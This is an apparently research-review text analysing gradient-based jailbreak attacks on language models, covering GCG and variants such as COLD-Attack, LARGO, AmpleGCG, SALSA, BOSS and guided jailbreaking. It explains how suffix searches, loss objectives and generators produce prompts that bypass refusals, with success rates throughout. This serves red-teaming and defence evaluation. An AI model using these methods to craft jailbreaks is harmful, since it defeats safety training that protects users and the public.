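Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG lowered its attack success rate on all three models. COLD-Attack found even more readable jailbreaks for most requests, so such prompts exist and the penalty evidently made them harder for GCG to find. GCG's 42% success rate on Mistral is probably too low, because its runs stopped as soon as an answer contained none of the listed refusal phrases, even if the answer was harmless.

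COLD-Attack can also reword the request, using a term in its objective that keeps the meaning similar. These paraphrases succeeded on 74 to 90% of requests across four models, compared with 2 to 36% for paraphrases from three ordinary tools. A suffix search could not find them, because it leaves the request unchanged.

Perplexity figures from different papers are hard to compare. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *CCJA*, retested COLD-Attack, using GPT-2 to measure perplexity and the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge success. On Llama-2, COLD-Attack now had a perplexity of 202, against 423 for GCG, and an ASR of 44%, against 65% for GCG. Their own method starts from a readable instruction and changes it inside a second language model, with a penalty for straying from the original. It reached an ASR of 62% on Llama-2 with a perplexity of 86, and it had a higher ASR than GCG on five of seven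 models.

An attacker can also restrict the alphabet. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, allowed only 256 Unicode characters that are invisible on screen. Most of these become fixed blocks of three or four tokens, so the search cannot change the tokens separately. Random search still reached an ASR of 100% on Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, 98% on Llama-2-7B and 80% on Llama-3.1-8B, while invisible suffixes chosen at random without a search reached at most 28%. The suffixes were 800 to 1,200 characters long, so even this small alphabet allows at least 10^1,926 of them.

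### From vectors back to text

Continuous relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens or a free vector during the search, instead of a single token, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it in small steps. Every real suffix is a special case of this relaxed form, so the best relaxed suffix has a loss at least as low as the best real one. However, a chatbot's users can only enter text, so the result must be converted back to single tokens after the search.

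On the purple model, one prompt position might hold 40% "violet", 35% "paint" and 25% "grape". The nearest real token is "violet", but the low loss may have depended on all three. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that the loss rises sharply when they replace such mixtures with their nearest tokens.

The method gradually reduces the number of tokens mixed at each position. After each step, it counts how many tokens of the target response the model predicts wrongly and allows each position an average of about e^(number wrong) tokens. With 11 wrong, the limit exceeds a vocabulary of 32,000 and has no effect. With one wrong, it is about 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix 14 positions keep three tokens and six keep two. With none wrong, every position holds a single token. The method also tests the nearest suffix with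 one token per position at each step and stops if it works.

This method succeeded on 96.2% of 520 requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 53.8% for GCG. Both used 20-token suffixes, and this method needed slightly less computation. GCG therefore failed on many requests for which a working 20-token suffix existed. The success rate was much lower without the gradual narrowing: 29% with a constant limit of one token per position, 62.3% with two and zero with three.

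The relaxed search made Llama-2 produce an exact string 32.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% for GCG. A combined version, which finishes with up to 100 steps of GCG, reached 75.4%. Searching over token mixtures seems to get close to a working prompt, which single-token swaps can then reach.

LARGO first optimises free vectors for the target response. Instead of looking for the nearest tokens, it then gives the vectors to the same model as if they were a user's message and has the model summarise that message. The summary becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, LARGO converts it back into vectors and repeats the process, up to 15 times. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, so a vector with a low loss often did not yield a working suffix at first.

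Li and colleagues report that LARGO had an attack success rate of 42% on Llama-2-7B, 51% on Llama-2-13B and 79% on Phi-3, compared with 39%, 20% and 54.5% for GCG. The average perplexity of LARGO's successful suffixes was between 26 and 65 on these models, while GCG's was above 3,000. GCG had to use 200-token suffixes, ten times its usual length, which may have handicapped it. With a stricter judge, the success rates on Llama-2-7B fell to 28% for LARGO and 25.5% for GCG.

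As a test of whether the optimised vectors mattered, the models also summarised random vectors. The resulting texts were readable but succeeded on only 2 to 5.5% of requests. The number of attempts could explain part of the gap, since fifteen independent tries at 2% each would succeed about 26% of the time. That is still well below the 42% for optimised vectors, so the summaries probably preserve some of what the optimisation found.

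### Which limits shrink the feasible region

Limits an attacker puts on the search do not make the model safer. If a developer tests only 20-token suffixes, the model is still vulnerable to any longer prompts that work. Perplexity penalties and continuous relaxation change which prompts the search is likely to find, but they don't remove any.

A filter in front of the model removes prompts, because a blocked prompt cannot produce an answer, but how much it removes depends on the form of the attack. One defence deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, checks each shortened version for harmful content, and rejects the prompt if any version is flagged. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, it reduced GCG's attack success rate to zero, but SlotGCG still succeeded on 52% of requests. The perplexity filter stopped both attacks, but neither tries to write readable text, unlike COLD-Attack and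 LARGO.

Further training changes the model and therefore the feasible region. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the ASR of suffix attacks by at least 30%, even with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For a simplified model, they proved an upper bound on the error that depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attack and M_train the length used in training. By this bound, training on suffixes twice as long is enough to defend against suffixes four times as long.

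A lower attack success rate (ASR) could also mean working suffixes still exist but are harder to find, as happened with the purple models. The training protected less well against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's ASR from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%.

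## Successful prompts that the search passes over

GCG keeps only the candidate with the lowest loss at each step and never tests whether the others would have jailbroken the model. A run can therefore generate thousands of working suffixes and still return one that fails.

### Testing every candidate

Liao and Sun ran GCG on 30 harmful requests, saved every candidate suffix, and tested each one on the model. This comes closest to a direct measurement of coverage because it counts the successes among all the suffixes the search evaluated.

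| | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with the lowest-loss suffix only | 20% | 93% |
| ASR if any candidate may succeed | 77% | 100% |
| Distinct successes per jailbroken request | 12,321 | 46,205 |
| Share of candidates, from steps × batch size | 4.8% of 256,000 | 36% of 128,000 |
| Share of candidates, from the paper's other pool sizes | 6.4% of 192,000 | 72% of 64,000 |

The table has two rows of shares because the paper gives conflicting pool sizes. It states 1,000 steps for Llama-2 and 500 for Vicuna, with 256 candidates per step, which would make 256,000 and 128,000 candidates, but its results list 192,000 and 64,000. Both listed totals are lower by exactly 250 steps' worth of candidates, so Liao and Sun may have left some steps out, though the paper doesn't mention it. The share for Llama-2 is about 5 or 6%, while the share for Vicuna could be anything from a third to nearly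 three quarters.

The averages also leave out requests with no successes. Llama-2 had seven such requests, and counting them as zeros lowers the share to between 3.7% and 4.9%.

The rise in ASR from 20% to 77% shows that for more than half of the requests, GCG had already computed the loss of a working suffix but returned one that failed. It is not a fair comparison of two attacks, because the first figure is based on one attempt per request and the second on up to 256,000.

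A larger sample had a similar density of successes. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) used saved candidates from runs on 445 requests to Llama-2, and 318 of those requests had at least one successful suffix. The classifier Beaver-Cost judged 6.64 million pairs of request and suffix successful, an average of about 20,900 for each of the 318 requests. That is 8 to 11% of the candidates, depending on the pool size.

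Beaver-Cost sometimes accepted answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, such as one that only explained a regular expression. With a stricter classifier, the count of successful prompts fell by 24% to about 15,900 per request, or 6 to 8% of the candidates.

### Why the share describes only one search path

These percentages don't measure the density of the feasible region, because all candidates at one step differ from the current suffix in at most one token. If the current suffix works and few swaps break it, nearly all 256 candidates count as distinct successes. The 12,321 successes on Llama-2 could in principle come from fewer than 50 such steps. On the purple model, "table river nine", "cloud river nine" and "table river spoon" would count as three successes, although they may all work for the same reason.

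The search has also spent hundreds of steps moving towards low-loss suffixes, which succeed more often than others. Multiplying 5% by the 10^90 possible suffixes would therefore give a meaningless estimate of the size of F_A.

Measuring the density of successful prompts requires a stated way of drawing prompts at random. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) defines one for best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that makes many random changes to a request and tries each version. For each request, the paper averages the probability of an unsafe answer over the random changes, using 10,000 changes in one part of the experiment. This average is a true density, but it covers altered versions of a request, not suffixes.

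One of Wu and Hilton's estimators uses gradients to guide its search and can correct for the bias this introduces. It draws each token independently, so the probability of drawing any given input is known. If the gradients made a successful input 1,000 times more likely than random drawing would, the estimator counts it as one thousandth of a success. GCG's candidates depend on every earlier choice in the run, so computing these weights for them is impractical.

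Another way to measure coverage is to plant a known number of suffixes and see what share of them a search finds. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that fine-tunes a model on rare "trap suffixes", so that attacks which converge on them leave recognisable traces. But the defence is meant to attract attacks, so the traps may be easier to find than other working suffixes.

### Why a low loss can go with a refusal

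The loss is a sum over the tokens of the target response:

L(x) = −Σ log p(t_k | x, t_1 … t_{k−1})

Each term is computed as if the model had already produced the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target is ten tokens long and starts with "Purple". The figures below are invented.

| | First target token | Each of the nine later tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 5% | 99% | 3.1 |
| Suffix B | 60% | 70% | 3.7 |

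GCG chooses suffix A because its loss is lower. But if the chatbot always picks the most probable token, only suffix B makes it open with "Purple". After suffix A it opens with something else, perhaps an apology, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. The 99% probabilities have no effect, because they apply only once the answer has begun with "Purple".

Liao and Sun examined suffixes that had a low loss but failed on Llama-2. They supplied the target tokens one at a time and recorded where the next one ranked among the model's predictions. It ranked at or near the top at every position except the first, where the model was more likely to begin a refusal. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not solve the problem.

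Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, also found that the first token was the hardest to optimise. They split GCG's 500 steps into two stages, optimising for only the first token and then for the whole target. On Llama-2, this raised the success rate on HarmBench test requests from 19.5% to 39.0%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was almost unchanged, at 84.4% with ordinary GCG and 84.3% with the two-stage search.

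The right opening doesn't guarantee success either. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* has a separate category for failed attacks in which the model begins with "Sure" and then refuses. Loss is still useful for guiding the search, since suffixes with lower loss succeed more often on average. But it is a poor way to choose the final suffix, because testing a few hundred answers would take little compute compared with the search.

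### Prompts that work only sometimes

GCG appears to miss some prompts that work on some attempts and fail on others. Researchers usually judge GCG's final prompt by a single answer, generated by taking the most probable token at each position. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) instead saved the prompts from every step of several attacks and randomly sampled many answers to each one.

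After 250 steps of GCG, sampling one answer per request gave an ASR of 37% on Llama-3.1-8B and 20% on Gemma-3-1B. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 79% and 87%, so Gemma no longer looked like the more robust model. Sampling more answers also takes little computation, since one step of GCG takes about as much as 92 answers.

Part of the increase comes from drawing many answers rather than from the search. Drawing 50 answers to each request without a suffix succeeded on 46% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Drawing 50 answers after five steps of GCG also succeeded on 46%, so the first few steps added nothing measurable. Later steps improved the prompts, mainly by making refusals less common. Among answers that were not refusals, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed.

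### Generators trained on successful suffixes

Liao and Sun used the suffixes that GCG had discarded to train a generator, also called AmpleGCG. They fine-tuned a language model on up to 200 successful suffixes for each of 318 requests, teaching it to write suffixes for a given request. AmpleGCG wrote 200 suffixes per request in about four seconds and jailbroke Llama-2-7B on 99 of 100 test requests. On average, 11 of the 200 suffixes (5.5%) worked, close to the share among GCG's own candidates.

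The test set included 56 requests for which every candidate from GCG's run had failed. AmpleGCG succeeded on 96% of them with 100 suffixes and on all of them with 1,000, so GCG had missed working suffixes for all 56.

However, most of these successes were within reach of a different GCG run. Liao and Sun also used GCG to optimise one suffix for 25 other requests at once and saved the best suffix at each step. For 80% of the 56 difficult requests, at least one of the 257 saved suffixes worked. The earlier runs evidently failed because of the paths they took.

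None of AmpleGCG's suffixes appeared among GCG's candidates. Liao and Sun present this as new coverage, but a suffix counts as new if it differs from every candidate by even one token, so the result is weak evidence that AmpleGCG found a new kind of jailbreak.

A method can also find more working suffixes per request but succeed on fewer requests. Liao and Sun compared two ways of drawing 1,000 suffixes from the generator. Beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, found 142 working suffixes per request, while a variant that penalises similar outputs found 38. But with 200 suffixes, the variant succeeded on 99% of requests and ordinary beam search on 94%.

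Kumar and colleagues trained AmpleGCG-Plus on all 5.05 million pairs that passed the stricter classifier, rather than a sample. With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 81% for AmpleGCG. An answer counted as harmful only if two judges agreed that it was. The number of working suffixes per request rose from 4.8 to 7.1.

AmpleGCG-Plus was also tested on a version of Llama-2 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful answers. It generated 200 suffixes for each of 520 requests and succeeded on only ten requests. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 worked, but 43 of the 65 working suffixes were not in its training data, so generators can produce successful suffixes that they were not trained on.

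### What SALSA's bound guarantees

SALSA, Rajput and Subramanyam's generator, produces suffixes without taking the request as input. It is a variational autoencoder: an encoder network compresses each training suffix into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network turns the list back into text. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into new suffixes. SALSA was trained on 1,686 suffixes from earlier GCG runs, about three quarters of them from Gemma-2-2B. These include suffixes from intermediate steps, because the final suffixes alone would cover only the end points of the search.

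Rajput and Subramanyam prove a bound on how far the generator's success rate can differ from that of its corpus. Let p_A be the distribution that gives every corpus suffix equal probability, and p_θ the distribution of the generator's output. Succ(p) is the average of J(s), the probability that suffix s works on a random request, over suffixes drawn from p. Then

|Succ(p_θ) − Succ(p_A)| ≤ ½ Σ |p_θ(s) − p_A(s)|

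The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no suffix in common. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. J(s) lies between 0 and 1, so moving 10% of the probability can change the average by at most 0.1. If the corpus has an average success rate of 30% and the distance is 0.1, the generator's average must lie between 20% and 40%.

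The bound is tight only for a generator that mostly copies its corpus, so it is of little use for one that writes new suffixes. Every suffix outside the corpus has zero probability under p_A, so if half of the generator's output is new, the distance is at least 0.5. The success rate could then be anything from 0 to 80%. If all the output is new, the distance is 1 and the bound rules out no success rate.

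Average success rate doesn't measure coverage, because a generator that always wrote the same suffix could have the same average as a varied one. The corpus also comes from GCG runs that aimed for an affirmative opening, so it contains few or no suffixes of the kinds that such runs don't reach. A generator that closely matches the corpus will also rarely write them. Rajput and Subramanyam acknowledge that SALSA can represent only patterns present in its corpus and call their results a lower bound on the vulnerability.

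SALSA may still combine those patterns in useful ways. On GPT-4o, 100 generated suffixes succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 32% for 100 drawn from the corpus, although the confidence intervals overlap. Individual suffixes rarely succeeded. On Llama-2-13B, trying one suffix per request succeeded on 5% of requests, while trying 100 succeeded on 96%.

Weak suffixes are to be expected in such a corpus. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, the source of the corpus, tested more than 1,000 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. At a threshold of τ = 0.5, few of these suffixes would belong to the high-risk set, although Rajput and Subramanyam assume that the whole corpus does.

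### Many short runs instead of one long run

A search can also reach more suffixes by dividing its steps among several runs. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called BOSS, which starts with ten runs of 30 steps each. It picks four of the resulting suffixes, continues each for another 50 steps, and returns one of the 14 saved suffixes. BOSS takes 500 steps in total, the same as one long run.

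BOSS also changes how the search picks suffixes. It excludes those with a low loss on too few training requests and ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all training requests and the average over the half of requests with the highest losses. This prevents very low losses on easy requests from hiding failures on difficult ones.

Xiao and colleagues optimised one suffix for 20 HarmBench requests on Llama-2-7B and tested it on 200 others. They applied BOSS to GCG, I-GCG and GJO, Yang and colleagues' attack with a relaxed target. In the two middle columns, they used the new ranking for only one of the two choices and the average loss for the other.

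| Attack | One long run | New ranking for runs to continue | New ranking for final suffix | Full BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

For GCG, changing only how BOSS chose the final suffix raised the attack success rate from 55.0% to 78.7%. The short runs had evidently produced better suffixes than the ones with the lowest average loss.

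The experiment doesn't show how much the short runs contribute by themselves, because no variant combines them with the average loss for both choices. With the total fixed at 500 steps, the average success rate on other models often peaked at around ten runs. The paper reports a rise from 70.5% to 81.0% for GCG on Yi-1.5-9B, but the standard deviations in that table are marked as placeholders, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

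BOSS still chooses its final suffix by loss, without checking the model's answers. It has only 14 suffixes to compare, so a judge could test them directly on the training requests, as the full version of RAILS does with its saved suffixes.

### What measures of diversity miss

Liao and Sun measured diversity by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The average distance between two suffixes was 28 for GCG's candidates on Llama-2 and 70 for AmpleGCG with 200 suffixes per request. Replacing every token in a 20-token suffix takes only 20 edits, so these figures presumably count characters, which gives long tokens more weight than short ones. Both averages also include suffixes that failed.

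Average pairwise distance doesn't distinguish a varied set of suffixes from a few tight clusters. If a set consists of two very different suffixes and a hundred near-copies of each, about half of all pairs are far apart, so the average is still fairly high.

Edit distance also doesn't measure how a suffix works. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* stopped the template tokens just before the answer from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks then failed, whether the suffix worked on many requests or few. So a large edit distance between two of these suffixes doesn't mean that they work differently.

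Other measures compare embeddings of whole texts, which are meant to reflect meaning. *NEXUS* (2025) scores a set of n successful attacks as

Diversity = 1 − (1/n²) Σ_{i>j} cos(x_i, x_j)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. As printed, the formula has a flaw. It adds up each pair once but divides by n², about twice the number of pairs. Ten identical attacks have 45 pairs with a similarity of 1, so they score 0.55 instead of 0. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) plots the whole distribution of pairwise similarities, which can reveal clusters that an average would hide.

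*JPRO* (2025) counts how many attempts a method needs to find a given number of attacks whose pairwise similarity is below 0.6. The count reflects how much effort it takes to find varied attacks, but it depends on the similarity threshold.

Attacks on the same request look similar partly because they all contain or imply that request. *CoFiBreak* (2026) removes this shared intent before comparing embeddings and rewards unusual strategies separately. Embedding models also learn mostly from readable text, so they may not distinguish meaningfully between unreadable strings such as GCG suffixes.

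A method can also lose diversity without losing effectiveness. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) followed language models as they learned to write attacks. In three training runs, the average cosine distance between attacks on the same request fell from about 0.23 to 0.14, while the attacks continued to succeed. The attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs but grew by only 16% in the third, so length alone probably does not explain the fall. The paper did not measure how many human strategies the attacks covered.

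*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found the same narrowing in an attacker that came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. One remedy kept the attacker's choice of tokens varied but left its dominant strategy unchanged. The paper concludes that a useful diversity signal probably has to compare strategies instead of tokens.

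## How a fixed target response narrows the search

GCG scores a prompt by the probability of one opening phrase, but a harmful answer can begin in many ways. A successful jailbreak can therefore score poorly if the model starts its answer with a heading or repeats the question first. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed target response keeps the search from finding many prompts that work, especially those that would also work on other models. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also argues that a fixed string limits the search to a narrow subset of harmful answers.

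When Yang and colleagues tested GCG-optimised prompts on other models, some of those models gave harmful answers that began with a title or heading instead of the target response. A prompt can therefore succeed without producing the target, at least on a model it was not optimised for.

Yang and colleagues call the usual objective a "forcing" loss because the search has to find tokens that make one particular opening sentence probable without telling the model to begin that way. They identify two unnecessary constraints in this task, which they call the response pattern constraint and the token tail constraint.

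### The response pattern constraint

Let q be the request, x the adversarial tokens and a the target response, which has k tokens. Let a^t be the first k tokens of the answer that the jailbroken model really gives. Yang and colleagues define

L(x) = −log p(a | q, x)

L^t(x) = −log p(a^t | q, x)

L_rp(x) = L(x) − L^t(x)

L(x) is the ordinary GCG loss, and L^t(x) is the loss on the real answer. The difference, L_rp, is the response pattern constraint, the extra loss a prompt incurs because the model's harmful answer is worded differently from the target. If the answer matches the target, L_rp is zero.

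In the purple example, Kim and colleagues count any answer that contains the word "purple" as unsafe. Suppose the target is "Purple is what you get", with one token per word, and a prompt makes the model answer "The mixture will be purple" with a probability of 60% but gives the target a probability of only 0.1% (both numbers are invented). The prompt usually succeeds, yet its GCG loss is 6.9. The loss on the real answer is only 0.5, and L_rp makes up the other 6.4.

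A second prompt makes the model describe "a blend of the two" 95% of the time but gives the target a probability of 1%, so its loss is 4.6. GCG minimizes loss, so it would keep the first prompt and drop the second, even though the second works.

A working prompt can score badly because of L_rp, but a search could not subtract that term, because L^t is computed from a jailbroken answer and there is none when the model refuses. A search that minimised the loss on the model's actual answer would also reward a confident refusal. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the target and try to bring the model's answer closer to it.

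### The token tail constraint

Even if the model's answer matches the target, the loss covers more tokens than it needs to. Yang and colleagues assume that the first s tokens are enough to commit the model to a harmful answer, and they split the loss at that point:

L^t(x) = L_safety(x) + L_tail(x)

L_safety(x) = −Σ log p(a^t_i | q, x, a^t_1 … a^t_{i−1}), for i from 1 to s

L_tail(x) = −Σ log p(a^t_i | q, x, a^t_1 … a^t_{i−1}), for i from s + 1 to k

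The full GCG loss is L_rp + L_safety + L_tail, where L_tail is the token tail constraint. Of these three terms, only L_safety measures something the attacker needs.

For the purple model, s can be 1, because an answer that opens with "Purple" is already unsafe. In the earlier example with a ten-token target, GCG ranked suffix A above suffix B, even though A gave "Purple" a probability of only 5% and B gave it 60%. L_safety was 3.0 for A and 0.5 for B, but L_tail was 0.1 for A and 3.2 for B, so the tail gave A the lower total loss. Scoring only the first token would rank B first.

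The tail can also penalise differences in layout. Yang and colleagues asked models to follow the target with a line that begins "Step 1". Llama-3 and Gemma tended to put this line in bold after a blank line, Llama-2 used plain text after a single line break, and Yi-1.5 used plain text after a blank line. A loss on every token favours one layout, even though layout doesn't affect whether the answer is harmful. Even when Llama-3 produced the whole target, some target tokens had probabilities below 90%.

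### Guiding the model to the target

Yang and colleagues propose an attack called Guided Jailbreaking Optimization (GJO), which was later combined with BOSS. It adds an instruction to the prompt to begin the answer in a particular way. On the purple model, the instruction would be to start with "Purple is what you get". If the model complies, its real answer is close to the target and L_rp is close to zero.

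The attack computes the loss on only the first two target tokens, which removes most of the tail. It also puts the optimised tokens before the request, unlike standard GCG. On Llama-3, Yang and colleagues found that a loss on two tokens was enough to optimise a prefix fully, while a suffix needed more. The change of position could also affect the results, but position alone probably explains little, because they report comparable success rates for prefixes and suffixes when the loss covered the whole target. They don't give the rates.

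### What the experiment found

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source model and requests from HarmBench. Each run optimised a single 100-token prompt on 20 training requests over 500 steps, with 128 candidates per step. Yang and colleagues then tested the prompt on 200 other requests, using HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. They ran each method three times. The baseline was GCG with a target suited to the source model, beginning "Here is" for Llama-3 and "Sure, here" for Llama-2.

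They also tested versions that removed only one constraint and repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source. The table gives the attack success rate on the source model, with its standard deviation over the three runs, and the average success rate on seven other models.

| Constraints in the loss | Llama-3 as source | Average on others | Llama-2 as source | Average on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
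| Both (GCG baseline) | 31.5% ± 27.6 | 18.4% | 50.8% ± 14.7 | 20.5% |
| Response pattern only | 25.8% ± 19.6 | 14.1% | 20.7% ± 7.6 | 18.6% |
| Token tail only | 51.0% ± 25.3 | 44.8% | 81.7% ± 1.2 | 49.3% |
| Neither (full method) | 85.2% ± 0.3 | 50.3% | 77.8% ± 1.5 | 49.9% |

On Llama-3, removing both constraints raised the success rate from 31.5% to 85.2%. Part of this gain came from more consistent results. GCG's success rate had a standard deviation of 27.6 over only three runs, so its best and worst runs were at least 47 points apart, and at least one run was much better than the average. The three runs of the full method had almost identical success rates.

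The response pattern constraint seems to matter more than the tail constraint. With Llama-3 as the source, removing the response pattern constraint alone raised the average success rate on other models by 26 points, and also removing the tail constraint added less than six. With Llama-2 as the source, also removing the tail constraint barely changed the average and slightly lowered the success rate on Llama-2 itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tail constraint has little effect there because Llama-2 already tends to produce the target's layout.

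Removing only the tail lowered the source success rate on Llama-2 from 50.8% to 20.7%. Yang and colleagues say this happened because the response pattern constraint was still restricting the optimisation. That could explain why the rate did not rise, but not why it fell so much.

The prompts optimised on Llama-3 also worked on requests from other datasets. On 320 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark built from regulations and company policies, their success rate against Llama-3 was 74.4%, compared with 37.9% for GCG. On 217 requests collected from real attacks, the rates were 75.1% and 29.2%. The average success rate on the seven other models, recalculated without Llama-3, was 72% on AIR-Bench, compared with 38% for GCG, and 46% on the real-attack requests, compared with 8%.

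The judge may have inflated some of these figures. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *JPS*, paired harmful requests with answers to different requests and found that the HarmBench classifier still counted 62% of the pairs as successful attacks. It may therefore count a harmful answer as a success even when the answer doesn't do what the user asked. This affects both methods, but not necessarily equally.

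### The loss and token-count analyses

To check whether the response pattern constraint was gone, Yang and colleagues compared the attack's loss with the loss on Llama-3's own answers to harmless requests. The loss on the first ten tokens of those answers was between 0.04 and 0.24. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the model typically assigned these tokens probabilities of 79 to 96%.

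GCG's loss stayed well above that range even after its prompts had begun to work, while the guided attack's loss was mostly inside it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the target now matches what the model would naturally say. That is reasonable, but the instruction is likely to lower the loss whatever else the prompt contains, because a model usually assigns a sentence a higher probability after a request to write it. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the search can reach more prompts.

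Another experiment kept the instruction and varied the number of target tokens in the loss. Going from two tokens to the full target reduced the success rate on Llama-3 from 85.2% to 71.8%. With Llama-2 as the target model, the rate fell from 21% to 2.5%, while on the less robust Qwen2 it stayed near 87%. The later target tokens thus seem to matter most when the prompts have to work on a well-defended model.

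The size of the effect on the source model is uncertain. The ablation gives a success rate of 51.0% on Llama-3 for what appears to be the same setting, with the instruction present and the full target in the loss. If so, removing the tail would raise the success rate by 34 points instead of 13. The ablation's rate for Llama-2 as a target, 4.7% with a standard deviation of 8.1, is only possible if one run reached about 14% and the other two were close to zero. With this much variation, three runs are too few to determine the size of the effect.

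### How much the instruction contributes

The guided attack changes the loss and also instructs the model, in the prompt, to begin its response with an agreeable sentence. That instruction alone might jailbreak some models. Yang and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to send each request with the instruction but without any optimised text.

This matters most for the results on other models, where most of the gain came with the instruction. Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 are comparatively easy to jailbreak, and they account for 87% of the total behind the 50.3% average. If the instruction alone works on these models, a good part of the apparent transfer does not come from the search.

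The closest substitute for the missing control is a handwritten template by Andriushchenko and colleagues that dictates the opening of the answer. Without an optimised suffix, it succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98% to Vicuna-13B, but on only 28% to GPT-4 Turbo, 20% to Gemma-7B and none to Llama-3-8B. These figures probably overstate what a single instruction could do, because the template is much more elaborate and also forbids common refusal phrases. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Llama-3 with a safety prompt that makes it harder to jailbreak.

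These results suggest that the instruction could explain much of the success on weak models but little of the 85.2% on Llama-3, which must come mostly from the optimised text. The instruction may still make that text easier to find.

Chen and colleagues, whose group shares several members with Yang's, found evidence of this in attacks on models that accept images. They optimised small changes to an image and put a similar instruction in the text. With the instruction, the loss levelled off after about 11 rounds instead of 16. All three models also began nearly every answer with the target, which they never did without the instruction.

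In the same work, the contribution of the text varied between models. The attack succeeded on 93.5% of HarmBench requests to InternVL2 with both the text and the optimised image, and on 18.5% with the text alone. The corresponding rates were 89.5% and 42.5% for Qwen2-VL, and 98% and 96.5% for MiniGPT-4. The image added almost nothing on MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. The text included a separately tuned steering prompt, so it was stronger than the instruction alone.

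A later comparison suggests that the opening instruction also helps GCG. Xiao and colleagues reran GCG and the guided attack on the same HarmBench split with the same judge, using a prompt template that contains the instruction, apparently for both methods. With Llama-2 as the source model, GCG now averaged 52.5% on seven other models and the guided attack averaged 59.1%. With Yi-1.5 as the source, the averages were 43.1% and 46.2%.

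Five of the other models appear in both papers. With Llama-2 as the source, the gap between the methods on these five was 38 points in the original experiment (27% against 65%) and 11 points in the rerun (49% against 60%), mostly because GCG did far better in the rerun. The instruction is the most likely reason, though Xiao and colleagues also used 20 optimised tokens instead of 100.

The choice of objective can still matter without any such instruction. When Xu and colleagues tested the parts of TAO-Attack, GCG with a template meant to make the model admit that its output is harmful succeeded on 55% of requests. Their improved token ranking raised this to 65%. When they dropped the template and used a loss that also discourages refusals, the rate rose to 100% with far fewer iterations. This supports the general claim that a badly chosen target can hold back a search, but it doesn't isolate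 either constraint that Yang and colleagues describe.

### Whether the search region became wider

The guided attack makes the target opening easier to obtain, but it still rewards only that opening. On the purple model, a prompt that produces "The mixture will be purple" would score badly with or without the instruction, because the loss still measures how likely "Purple" is as the first word. Yang and colleagues found that, on other models, GCG's harmful answers often departed from the target, while the successful guided answers reliably began with it. They describe this as better control over the jailbreak, and it is, but it also means that the attack doesn't extend the search to prompts that yield harmful answers with different wording.

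Adding the instruction also changes the form of the prompt, and the feasible region is defined for prompts of a given form. GCG searches for tokens that work next to the request alone, while the guided attack searches for tokens that work next to the request and an instruction. A 100-token string might succeed in one setting and fail in the other. The higher success rate could mean that the second setting has more working strings or that the search finds them more easily. Neither would show that the original search region has grown.

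Yang and colleagues also define the search region as a subset of the feasible region, but prompts with a low loss can fail to jailbreak the model. *Snare* reports an extreme example in which GCG's loss kept falling as the budget for attacking the defended model grew, but its success rate stayed at zero.

The poor results from removing only the tail are better explained without the subset assumption. A prompt that makes the whole target probable makes the first two tokens at least as probable, so for any fixed loss threshold, scoring only those two tokens keeps every prompt that scored well before and usually adds others. The search region grew, but the success rate on Llama-2 fell by 30 points. Many of the added prompts may lead the model to write "Sure, here" and then continue harmlessly. The tail would have excluded some of these, so it can be useful when the prompt contains no instruction.

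Yang and colleagues infer the sizes of regions of prompt space from success rates and never measure them directly. Each run produces only one prompt. The 85.2% for Llama-3 is the share of 200 requests on which a prompt worked, averaged over three prompts, which can't show how many other prompts would score well on the objective.

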